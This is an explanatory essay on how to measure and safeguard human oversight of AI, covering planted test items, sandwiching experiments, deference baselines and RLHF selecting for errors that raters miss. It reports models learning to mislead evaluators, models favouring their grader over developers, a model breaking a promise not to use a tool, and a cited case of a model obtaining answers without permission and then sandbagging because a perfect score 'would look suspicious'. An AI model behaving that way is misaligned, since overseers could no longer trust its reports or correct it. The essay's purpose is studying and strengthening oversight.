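### Tests hidden in ordinary work

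Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback messages the machine shows officers after they find a projected threat, miss one, or raise an alarm when the machine had projected nothing.

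Many countries require the system. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), EU rules require officers at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again if their hit rate falls below a minimum. The average hit rate at the airport studied was 88%. An officer can raise her hit rate simply by flagging more bags, so an employer that uses planted items to judge people should also track their false alarms. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using aggregated data to assess individuals, which makes sense because a few planted items can show little about an officer's accuracy.

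Forensic laboratories have a similar problem, because examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test and can be more careful than with an ordinary case. In a blind test, the laboratory's quality staff disguise the test as real casework. Callan Hundl and colleagues reported in 2020 on a blind testing programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center that covered work from drug analysis to fingerprints. Between 2015 and 2018, quality staff submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Disguising the tests takes work, but they then cover the whole process, including receiving the evidence and writing up the result.

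A planted code change would need the same care. It would need a believable request and history, and a safeguard to stop it from going live if the engineer approved it. She should know that the company runs such tests, but not which changes are tests.

### Rare flaws and the share of test items

Planting too many flaws changes the behaviour that the company wants to measure. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in a simulated baggage screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

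Some of this may come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that people who almost always answer "nothing there" may start giving that answer too quickly. That explanation fits a fast laboratory task better than a medical report, but the effect appears in medicine too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

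The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. The radiologists' false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory. That difference was not statistically significant, but it would be expected if rarity mainly makes people demand more evidence before they report something.

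The laboratory session alone would have overestimated the hit rate, which was 88% there but 70% in the clinic. The engineer normally sees about 4 flawed changes among 200 each week, or 2%. If the company planted all 59 test flaws in one week, about 24% of her changes would be flawed. If it planted two a week, the share would be about 3%, but the test would take 30 weeks. Testing several reviewers at once would produce an average sooner, but the company would learn less about her.

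The rarity of each type of flaw also matters. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An engineer who often sees billing flaws may therefore still be poor at spotting a kind of flaw that turns up once a year.

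Planted items might also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, made the students better at finding Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. However, when there were two possible targets and the added displays contained only one, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often.

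This means that a test can overstate a person's accuracy. If the company plants only billing flaws, the engineer may get better at finding those but no better at finding missing permission checks. Her test score would rise, which would look like a general improvement. To avoid this, the company should plant every type of flaw it intends to trust her to find, and occasionally a type she has not seen in a test before.

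It is unclear how much planted items help in real work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen. Reading code is also very different from looking for a letter in a visual search task. AISI says more research is needed on the underlying problem, in which an auditor watches a stream of AI actions that are nearly all fine.

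### Test items that mislead

A test item is much less useful if the overseer can recognise it as a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% when the machine projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for a bag. Officers could learn to look for the artefacts instead of the weapons. Planted code could have similar giveaways, such as a change that nobody had discussed beforehand.

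Test items may also be too easy if they all come from flaws that reviewers have caught, because that leaves out the flaws reviewers miss. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this by including mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal a year or two before the cancer was diagnosed, although it was visible in hindsight. The company can likewise include flaws that passed review and later caused an incident. Its test would still leave out flaws nobody has discovered, so her measured hit rate will probably be somewhat too high.

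Items from last year's work don't cover the agents' newer kinds of flaws, and a change at the bank can make the items' recorded answers wrong. Each item should carry the date when someone last confirmed its answer, and the company should keep adding items from recent incidents.

### Sandwiching

For some questions the company has no answer key and can't easily make one. Researchers on scalable oversight routinely face this problem. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to test oversight methods despite it. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, and the experts then check how well they did.

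One of Cotra's examples was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only good medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. If they thought they had succeeded, doctors could check. The overseers have to work without expert help because the aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, so that people could use them where no expert can check.

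*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, simplified test in which participants answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with a language model however they liked. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. The study used existing answer keys in place of experts.

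| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, answers pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either they or the model did alone. Participants said it helped to ask the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and to ask for quotations that they could look up in the story.

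But confidence rose more than accuracy on the exam questions. Average confidence rose 26 points, from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while accuracy rose 18 points. Even when the pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, only 81% of the answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

The experiment was also small, with five participants per task. The analysis left out one participant from each task because that person, working without help, did far better than the others and better than the model. This kept the model "sandwiched" but made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers of such tasks would not. This probably taught them little, as their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between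 the first and second halves, but it meant they didn't have to decide for themselves whether their method worked.

### The deference baseline

People and the model may have done better together because people learned to catch the model's mistakes, or simply because they had some knowledge the model lacked. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Confirmation Bias* by going back to the MMLU conversations. If cross-examining the model was what helped, longer conversations might have produced better answers. Instead, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, but not on the QuALITY questions.

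Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks she knows half the answers, is right on 90% of those, and can only guess among four options on the others. Alone, she scores 57.5%. If a model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, and she accepts its answer whenever she would have guessed, she scores 77.5%, close to what Bowman and colleagues measured, without detecting any of the model's mistakes. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 92.5%, so she would do better to accept all of its answers.

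The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. Hard questions may lead to longer conversations, in which case the extra messages would be a sign of difficulty, not evidence that questioning was useless. But it does show that a person and a model can beat either one alone without any real oversight. It also can't explain the QuALITY results, since the participants could hardly have known the answers to questions about stories they had no time to read.

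Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Participants gave their own answer, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers gave them the questioning strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, and chose each person's questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

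In the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants got about 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answers. They moved only about half as far towards the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or done both. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the chat.

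Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. They scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. Only the 69% was significantly below the model's own 75%. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, although that comparison was not planned. Participants who had not read the arguments had better Brier scores, probably because they trusted the model more and it was usually right. That better calibration would disappear if the model became less reliable.

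Participants in that experiment had nothing to check the model against, and they spent only about seven minutes on each question. So Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, over several weeks. The freelancers stated their confidence, read an answer written by GPT-4, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and stated their confidence a final time. The researchers told them the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written.

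The list did not help. Freelancers with it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts looked at the lists for the questions the model had got wrong and thought only about 39% of the suggestions would steer a beginner towards the right answer.

More worryingly, after checking online, the freelancers were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same was true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Many seem to have treated a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One who got nowhere researching a legal question wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

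Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They scored 73% on average, about the same as the others, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered the others' scores. But a company could easily have its overseers write down their own verdict before they see the AI's, and would then know how often they change it for the worse.

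These experiments used simple methods, non-experts and models that are now old, so they don't show that better methods would fail. They do show that designers need to check that people working with the AI beat both their own accuracy without it and the deference baseline, which is the accuracy reached by accepting whatever the AI says. Beating that baseline is often difficult. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and did better than either alone when the people were better.

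For the engineer, deferring means approving every change. That would be right on 980 of the 1,000 changes, while she is right on only 947. But those totals count a double charge and a needless delay as equally bad. Compared with approving everything, she stops 16 flaws and blocks 49 sound changes. Leaving aside the time she spends, her review is worthwhile if a flaw that goes live does more than about three times as much harm as blocking a sound change. If the agents improved so that only 0.2% of changes were flawed, and she judged as well as before, a flaw would have to do about 31 times as much harm to justify her review.

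Her approvals can be unsafe even if she beats the baseline. On the unfamiliar designs she stops 2 flaws and blocks about 5 sound changes, which is probably better than approving everything. But 3 of the 93 changes she approves are flawed, and the company may well decide this is too many for code that handles payments.

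## Guarding against outputs shaped to win approval

An overseer's measured error rate describes only the outputs in the test. If her verdicts also train the system, its later outputs will be different, because training makes whatever she approves more common. This usually improves the outputs, since she mostly approves good work, but she also approves the mistakes she can't see, and training reinforces those too.

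### Selection without intent

No step of RLHF checks whether an output is correct. Training makes errors rarer only when raters spot them and give them low scores, because an error that raters miss scores as well as a correct answer.

Suppose the payments company starts its agents on a new kind of work and repeatedly trains them on the engineer's verdicts. At first, 70% of their outputs are correct, 28% are wrong in a way she can see, and 2% are wrong in a way she can't. She approves 20% of the visibly wrong outputs and 90% of the correct ones. She also approves 90% of those with hidden errors, because they look correct to her. For simplicity, assume that after each round of training, the agents produce the three kinds in the same proportions as among the outputs she just approved.

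She approves 704 of the first 1,000 outputs. Of those approvals, 630 are correct, 56 are visibly wrong and 18, or 2.6%, have hidden errors.

| | Correct | Visibly wrong | Hidden errors | All errors | Hidden share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 7% |
| After round 1 | 89.5% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 24% |
| After round 2 | 95.4% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 59% |
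| After round 3 | 96.8% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 87% |

The agents are now much better, and hidden errors are only slightly more common than before. But the engineer's review has lost most of its value. She stopped 75% of flawed outputs at the start and stops 19% after three rounds, although she judges each kind of output exactly as she did before. Of the next 1,000 outputs, about 32 are flawed. She stops about 6 of those and blocks 97 sound ones. A company that still relied on the 75% it measured earlier would greatly overestimate the share of flawed outputs she stops.

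*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes changes like these with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the equation reduces to:

change in share = current share × (approval rate with the trait ÷ average approval rate − 1)

The engineer approves 90% of hidden errors but only 70.4% of all outputs, so the share of hidden errors rises by about 0.6 percentage points in the first round. By the third round, her average approval rate is close to 90% and the share has almost stopped rising. In the paper's toy experiment, reward depended only on an action's quality, but a second trait still spread when it was correlated with quality. The trait could not spread if no action displayed it, which suggests removing hidden errors before training on approval begins. If the agents had started with 0.2% hidden errors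 instead of 2%, they would have ended with about 0.3%.

The outlook is worse if hidden errors are more persuasive than correct answers. That could easily happen, because an invented explanation can be tidier than a true one. Suppose the engineer approves 99% of hidden errors and everything else stays the same. Total errors fall to about 4% after three rounds, then rise to 16% after twenty and pass the original 30% after twenty-nine, when nearly all of them are hidden. Her approval rate rises throughout, from 71% to 93%, so anyone who watched only that rate would think the answers were steadily improving.

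All of this can happen even if the agent neither knows what the engineer can see nor wants to fool her. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process. It gives conditions under which a bias in people's preferences skews the reward, which then shifts the model's behaviour.

### Does this happen with real evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. One used questions about long stories from QuALITY, reduced to two options each. The other used programming problems from APPS, with an average of 34 test cases each. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the story answers, with three minutes for each. They also hired ten students who knew Python to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each, and the students could run the programs on their own test cases.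 Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest test cases. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

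| After RLHF | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses these results as evidence, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward. On programs, the evaluators' hit rate fell from about 70% to 52%.

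The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. On questions about the stories, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the new models.

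In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the story experiment with the general reward and found serious problems with the original training setup. The training code had cut stories to roughly a tenth of their average length, and in 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether the answer was right.

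Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but used the cut stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text explains much of the difference, and the other changes explain some of it. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect found in programming.

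The original researchers replied on the forum LessWrong, where the critique appeared as *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies also cut long texts, and that a reward model that isn't shown the story resembles a rater who has no time to read it. That is a fair description of some rating work. But the 2024 paper presented the setup as standard practice, and its readers could not have known about either choice.

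The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading by default, but it also helps show when the problem is likely. A reward model that was not given the story was working outside its competence, so training on its scores improved persuasion without changing accuracy. When the reward model had the story, the same kind of training improved accuracy. Wen and colleagues had found something similar in an additional experiment, where a model trained on a reward for actual correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The critics also accept that training on feedback has led production systems to mislead people, although those systems learned from their users' reactions rather than hired raters' verdicts.

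The payments company can therefore train much more safely on the engineer's verdicts about billing rules, which she can check, than on her verdicts about unfamiliar designs, which she can judge only by their tidiness.

### Models that follow their grader

Selection can preserve hidden errors even in a model that doesn't know who judges it, but a model that knows could also adjust its behaviour to whatever its judge rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

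The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the automated grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. For the other copy, the documents claimed the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated:

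gap = share using single quotes when the grader prefers them − share when leadership prefers them

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over leadership's. The two preferences must conflict, because a helpful model told only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that everyone else shared it. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but worked less well on the one trained to please users.

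Højmark and colleagues then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A company that tested the late version only while it believed honesty was rewarded would have seen the 9% rate, and might have trusted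 it with work where it believed finishing the task was rewarded instead.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, using versions of a model that OpenAI had not given safety training. The grader in the invented documents was also automated. It seems reasonable to expect models to learn about human raters in the same way, since both determine the reward, but this experiment didn't test that.

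Models trained to cheat on coding tests were also more inclined to follow the grader. In one such model, built from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one coding-style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. In another, built from Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

A model that reasons about its judges can also hide the cues they use. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An overseer checking for implausibly good results would have found nothing wrong.

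### Errors in AI-produced alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues apply the selection argument to research on AI alignment, where often nobody has an answer key. They assume that the AI agents doing the research are not secretly working against anyone. They still expect errors to be harder to find than in human research, for four reasons:

- **Optimisation pressure:** Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Human researchers also want approval, but training pushes agents towards it much harder.
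- **Alien mistakes:** Some errors are less obvious than a giveaway file name. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could reveal itself through features that no reviewer would think to check.
- **Arguments people cannot evaluate:** A solution might rely on unfamiliar concepts, or on rules of thumb that an agent picked up from more data than anyone could read.
- **Correlated errors:** Agents that share weights, data and training are likely to make the same mistakes.

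The last reason can ruin a safety assessment even when each study looks sound. Suppose ten studies conclude that a new system is safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, there is at least a 10% chance that they all fail together. The paper's introduction adds the volume of research as a fifth reason, because more of these connections can go unnoticed in a larger body of evidence.

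These reasons are mostly arguments about future research, and some have more evidence behind them than others. The experiments on RLHF give some support to the first reason. Developers can already see that agents share weights and data, but they still need to measure how much the agents' research errors overlap.

One reply on LessWrong to Bowkis and colleagues is that people will learn to distrust AI-produced research. If they know that some of it is bad but can't tell which part, they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, the main loss is productivity, because cautious readers stay close to what they already believed. This seems right for scattered errors, but discounting helps less with shared ones, because a reader who gives each of ten studies half its normal weight may still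 fail to notice that they all depend on the same assumption.

In another reply, someone who works on testing physical AI systems described how engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for missing ones. This makes part of a vague judgment about safety measurable. The commenter thought the hardest remaining problem would be systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

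In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work and more worried about conceptual research. He argues that much experimental work looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Jan Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* describes research as being automated gradually, so safeguards can improve along with the models. At Anthropic, Claude already writes almost all research code and does most of the transcript reading. But Leike allows that tasks requiring research taste may become a bottleneck.

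Gradual change gives reviewers more chances to learn, but only if they find out when they were wrong. Otherwise, each generation of agents can pass the same flawed review as the last. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting the research into smaller questions will fully solve this problem.

### Safeguards and their costs

All of the following safeguards help with some hidden errors, and each can fail in its own way.

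| Safeguard | Main cost | How it can fail | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors whose ratings never enter training | Expert time | The auditors have the same blind spots as the raters | Audits find nothing, but serious incidents continue |
| Later rechecks against outcomes | Slower training | Some errors have no visible outcome | A full check of a random sample finds errors that nobody had reported |
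| More time per case | Fewer cases, or more reviewers | Reviewers lack knowledge, not time | Their hit rate stays the same when their time doubles |
| Training models to write checkable answers | Often some accuracy | Wrong answers also become more convincing | People approve more of the wrong answers in a test |
| Stopping optimisation early | More visible errors remain | Nobody can tell from approval when to stop | Audited accuracy falls while approval rises |

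**Separate auditors** need a way to find errors that the raters miss. A second engineer with the same training and the same twelve minutes would approve most of the hidden errors too. An auditor might instead have a full day, specialist knowledge or a much larger set of tests. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, checking programs against the official answers showed that correctness barely changed while approval rose by 14 points. A company can spot the same pattern by tracking approval and correctness for each new version of its agents. This takes a fair amount of work, because after three rounds in the example about 28 outputs in 1,000 have hidden errors, so finding ten of them would take about 360 thorough checks.

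The company can also easily let the auditors' ratings back into training by accident. Suppose it trains ten versions of its agents and releases the one that the auditors rate highest. This selects for whatever the auditors miss, though much more weakly than thousands of training steps would. The company could keep some auditors out of development decisions and use them only to check the version it intends to release.

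**Later rechecks** use consequences that nobody could see at the time of the review. The company could wait until the month's accounts are settled before it trains on the engineer's approvals. Suppose this exposes half of the hidden errors she approved, and the company withdraws those approvals. If a random half is exposed each time, total errors after three rounds are 0.8% instead of 3.2%. But the half may not be random, because customers are much more likely to complain about overcharges than undercharges. If the recheck always exposes the same half of the error types, total errors are 1.8%, and about three-quarters of them are types it never exposes.

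Waiting for real outcomes can take months. *RLHS* (2025) instead proposes simulating what would happen after an answer, then asking for feedback. This is faster, but an error in the answer can remain hidden if the simulation repeats it.

**More time** helps reviewers catch some errors they would otherwise miss. The people who wrote QuALITY's answer key had no time limit, whereas the evaluators in the RLHF experiment had three minutes. That experiment didn't vary the limit, so it can't show how much extra time would have helped. But time isn't always what reviewers lack. The freelancers in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues had about 20 minutes per question and still did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. If the engineer spent 24 minutes on each change instead of 12, the company would need a second engineer to review the same 200 changes a week. Before hiring one,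 it could test whether the extra time improves her hit rate on a few dozen items with known answers.

**Training for checkable answers** changes the outputs instead of the overseer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful prover" learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky prover" learned to write incorrect ones that fooled it. As training progressed, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

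The method therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people. A company could use that model's outputs as difficult test items, provided it kept them away from its real products. The verifier has to learn from solutions known to be right or wrong, so the method is easiest to use where ground truth is available. It may not carry over to questions without an answer key.

Checkable answers can also be less accurate, a problem known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by training one model, the solver, only to be correct, and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a weaker model can check. In the paper's experiments, this removed the loss of accuracy. The translation has to be faithful, because a translator that tidied up a faulty solution would hide the error from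 the person checking it.

**Stopping early** is the simplest safeguard, but it helps only in some cases. In the first version of the example, where hidden errors are exactly as persuasive as correct answers, total errors fall in every round. Stopping after one round would leave 10.5% of outputs wrong instead of 3.2%, although the engineer could catch many of the extra errors. In the second version, where hidden errors are more persuasive, it is best to stop after three rounds. The engineer's approval rate keeps rising after that, so the company would need audits to find the best stopping point. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden increase in a model's tendency to side with its grader could be another warning sign during training, but they say this still needs testing.

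## Breaking hard questions into ones a person can judge

The most direct way to keep overseers within their competence is to give them only questions they can judge well. If a question is too hard, someone splits it into easier ones, different people answer those, and a set procedure combines their answers. This works only if people judge the easier questions well and combining their answers resolves the original question.

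### Why smaller questions might be safer

In 2018, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, worked out a version of this idea that he called security amplification. He was worried about "attacks", inputs that make a careful person stop being honest and helpful, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding more people doesn't solve the problem, because ten people who think alike will all fall for the same argument.

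Christiano hoped that even the simplest attack that could mislead a person would have to be fairly complex. Suppose a group splits every question until the pieces are too simple to split further, and nobody has to read the original in full. If every piece is simpler than the simplest attack, no member ever sees an attack. The group is then harder to mislead than any one member, and a group made up of such groups should be harder still.

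The same reasoning might apply to ordinary misjudgments. A long code change has more places for a subtle flaw than a single line does, so the engineer may judge the line more reliably.

To make the argument precise, Christiano needed a measure of complexity. Imagine asking someone to make up questions at random, by any harmless method, and let μ(Q) be the probability that the result is the question Q. The complexity of Q is then:

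k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

A question's complexity in bits can be defined as the negative base-2 logarithm of its chance of coming up, so rarer questions are more complex. A question with a 1 in 1,024 chance has a complexity of 10 bits, and halving the chance adds one bit. Christiano did not think this was the right definition and expected to find a better one.

He also assumed that, half of the time, the person makes up a question by thinking of some larger question, splitting it into N subquestions and picking one. This lets us work out when a subquestion Q′ is simpler than its source Q. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that could lead to Q′, then:

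μ(Q′) > [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

The 2 is there because the person uses this method half the time, and the N because Q′ is one of N subquestions. Q′ is therefore simpler than Q if Q accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets. In other words, someone who sees only Q′ should have at most a 1 in 2N chance of guessing where it came from.

With 16 subquestions, each must discard about 5 bits of information about its source to guarantee that it is simpler than the source. This means it could have come from about 32 equally likely sources. "Does this function check the user's permission?" passes because it could come from the review of any of thousands of changes. A subquestion that quotes the whole change fails because it could only have come from that change. A subquestion with 100 equally likely sources is at least 100/32 (about three) times as likely as each of them, which makes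 it at least 1.6 bits simpler. With only ten such sources, it isn't guaranteed to be simpler.

However, a question that is simple in this sense can still be very hard. "Will this system be safe to use in ten years?" is short and common, but nobody can answer it reliably. The measure is more useful for estimating how much room an input leaves for manipulation. A designer would still have to test how well people judge the small questions.

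### How much a person may see

Christiano thought it was fairly safe to assume that 10⁸ random questions would not include an attack, but fairly unsafe to assume the same about 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

Christiano proposed checking the lower figure by brute force. Someone who makes up a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about 2 million. He guessed that people trying to find attacks would succeed at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as people asking at random. On that guess, a year's work by ten people would match 20 million to 2 billion random questions. He would have been surprised if the search turned up an attack on a careful overseer, and he thought people could probably train the overseer to resist any attack it did find.

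Such a search can find only failures that the testers recognise. They would probably notice if an argument had persuaded an overseer to commit sabotage, but they might share her mistaken belief that a piece of code is safe.

The alignment researcher William Saunders pointed out that people were confusing two different schemes for breaking up tasks. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day for each task, may read as much of the material as she can, and passes parts of the task to others. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, finite list, but she can pass material on to others without reading it. To check whether document A follows rule B, for example, she might ask one colleague what B requires and another whether A contains it, without reading either herself.

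Saunders treated Christiano's two figures as possible lengths for that list, and worked out how much a person could see at once.

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

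Typical English allows more words because it is predictable, so there are far fewer likely ten-word sentences than possible ones.

People could in principle check every input on a finite list, and then no amount of training could lead an AI system to an input that nobody had checked. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 a year, checking 10⁸ inputs would take 500 person-years, which is a lot of work but possible, while a list of 10³⁰ inputs would be far too long to check.

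High-bandwidth oversight keeps much more of a person's ordinary judgment than low-bandwidth oversight does, and researchers can try it today. But a misleading input can get through, and the person it misleads can pass it on to others. Saunders warned against crediting a single scheme with both the plausibility of high-bandwidth oversight and the security of low-bandwidth oversight.

### Skills that need the whole

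Wei Dai raised the example of translation. A good translator has learned from an enormous number of sentences but can't write most of that knowledge down. She can use it only by translating whole sentences. If ten people each see one word of a sentence, none of them can use that knowledge, and the group may do little better than a dictionary.

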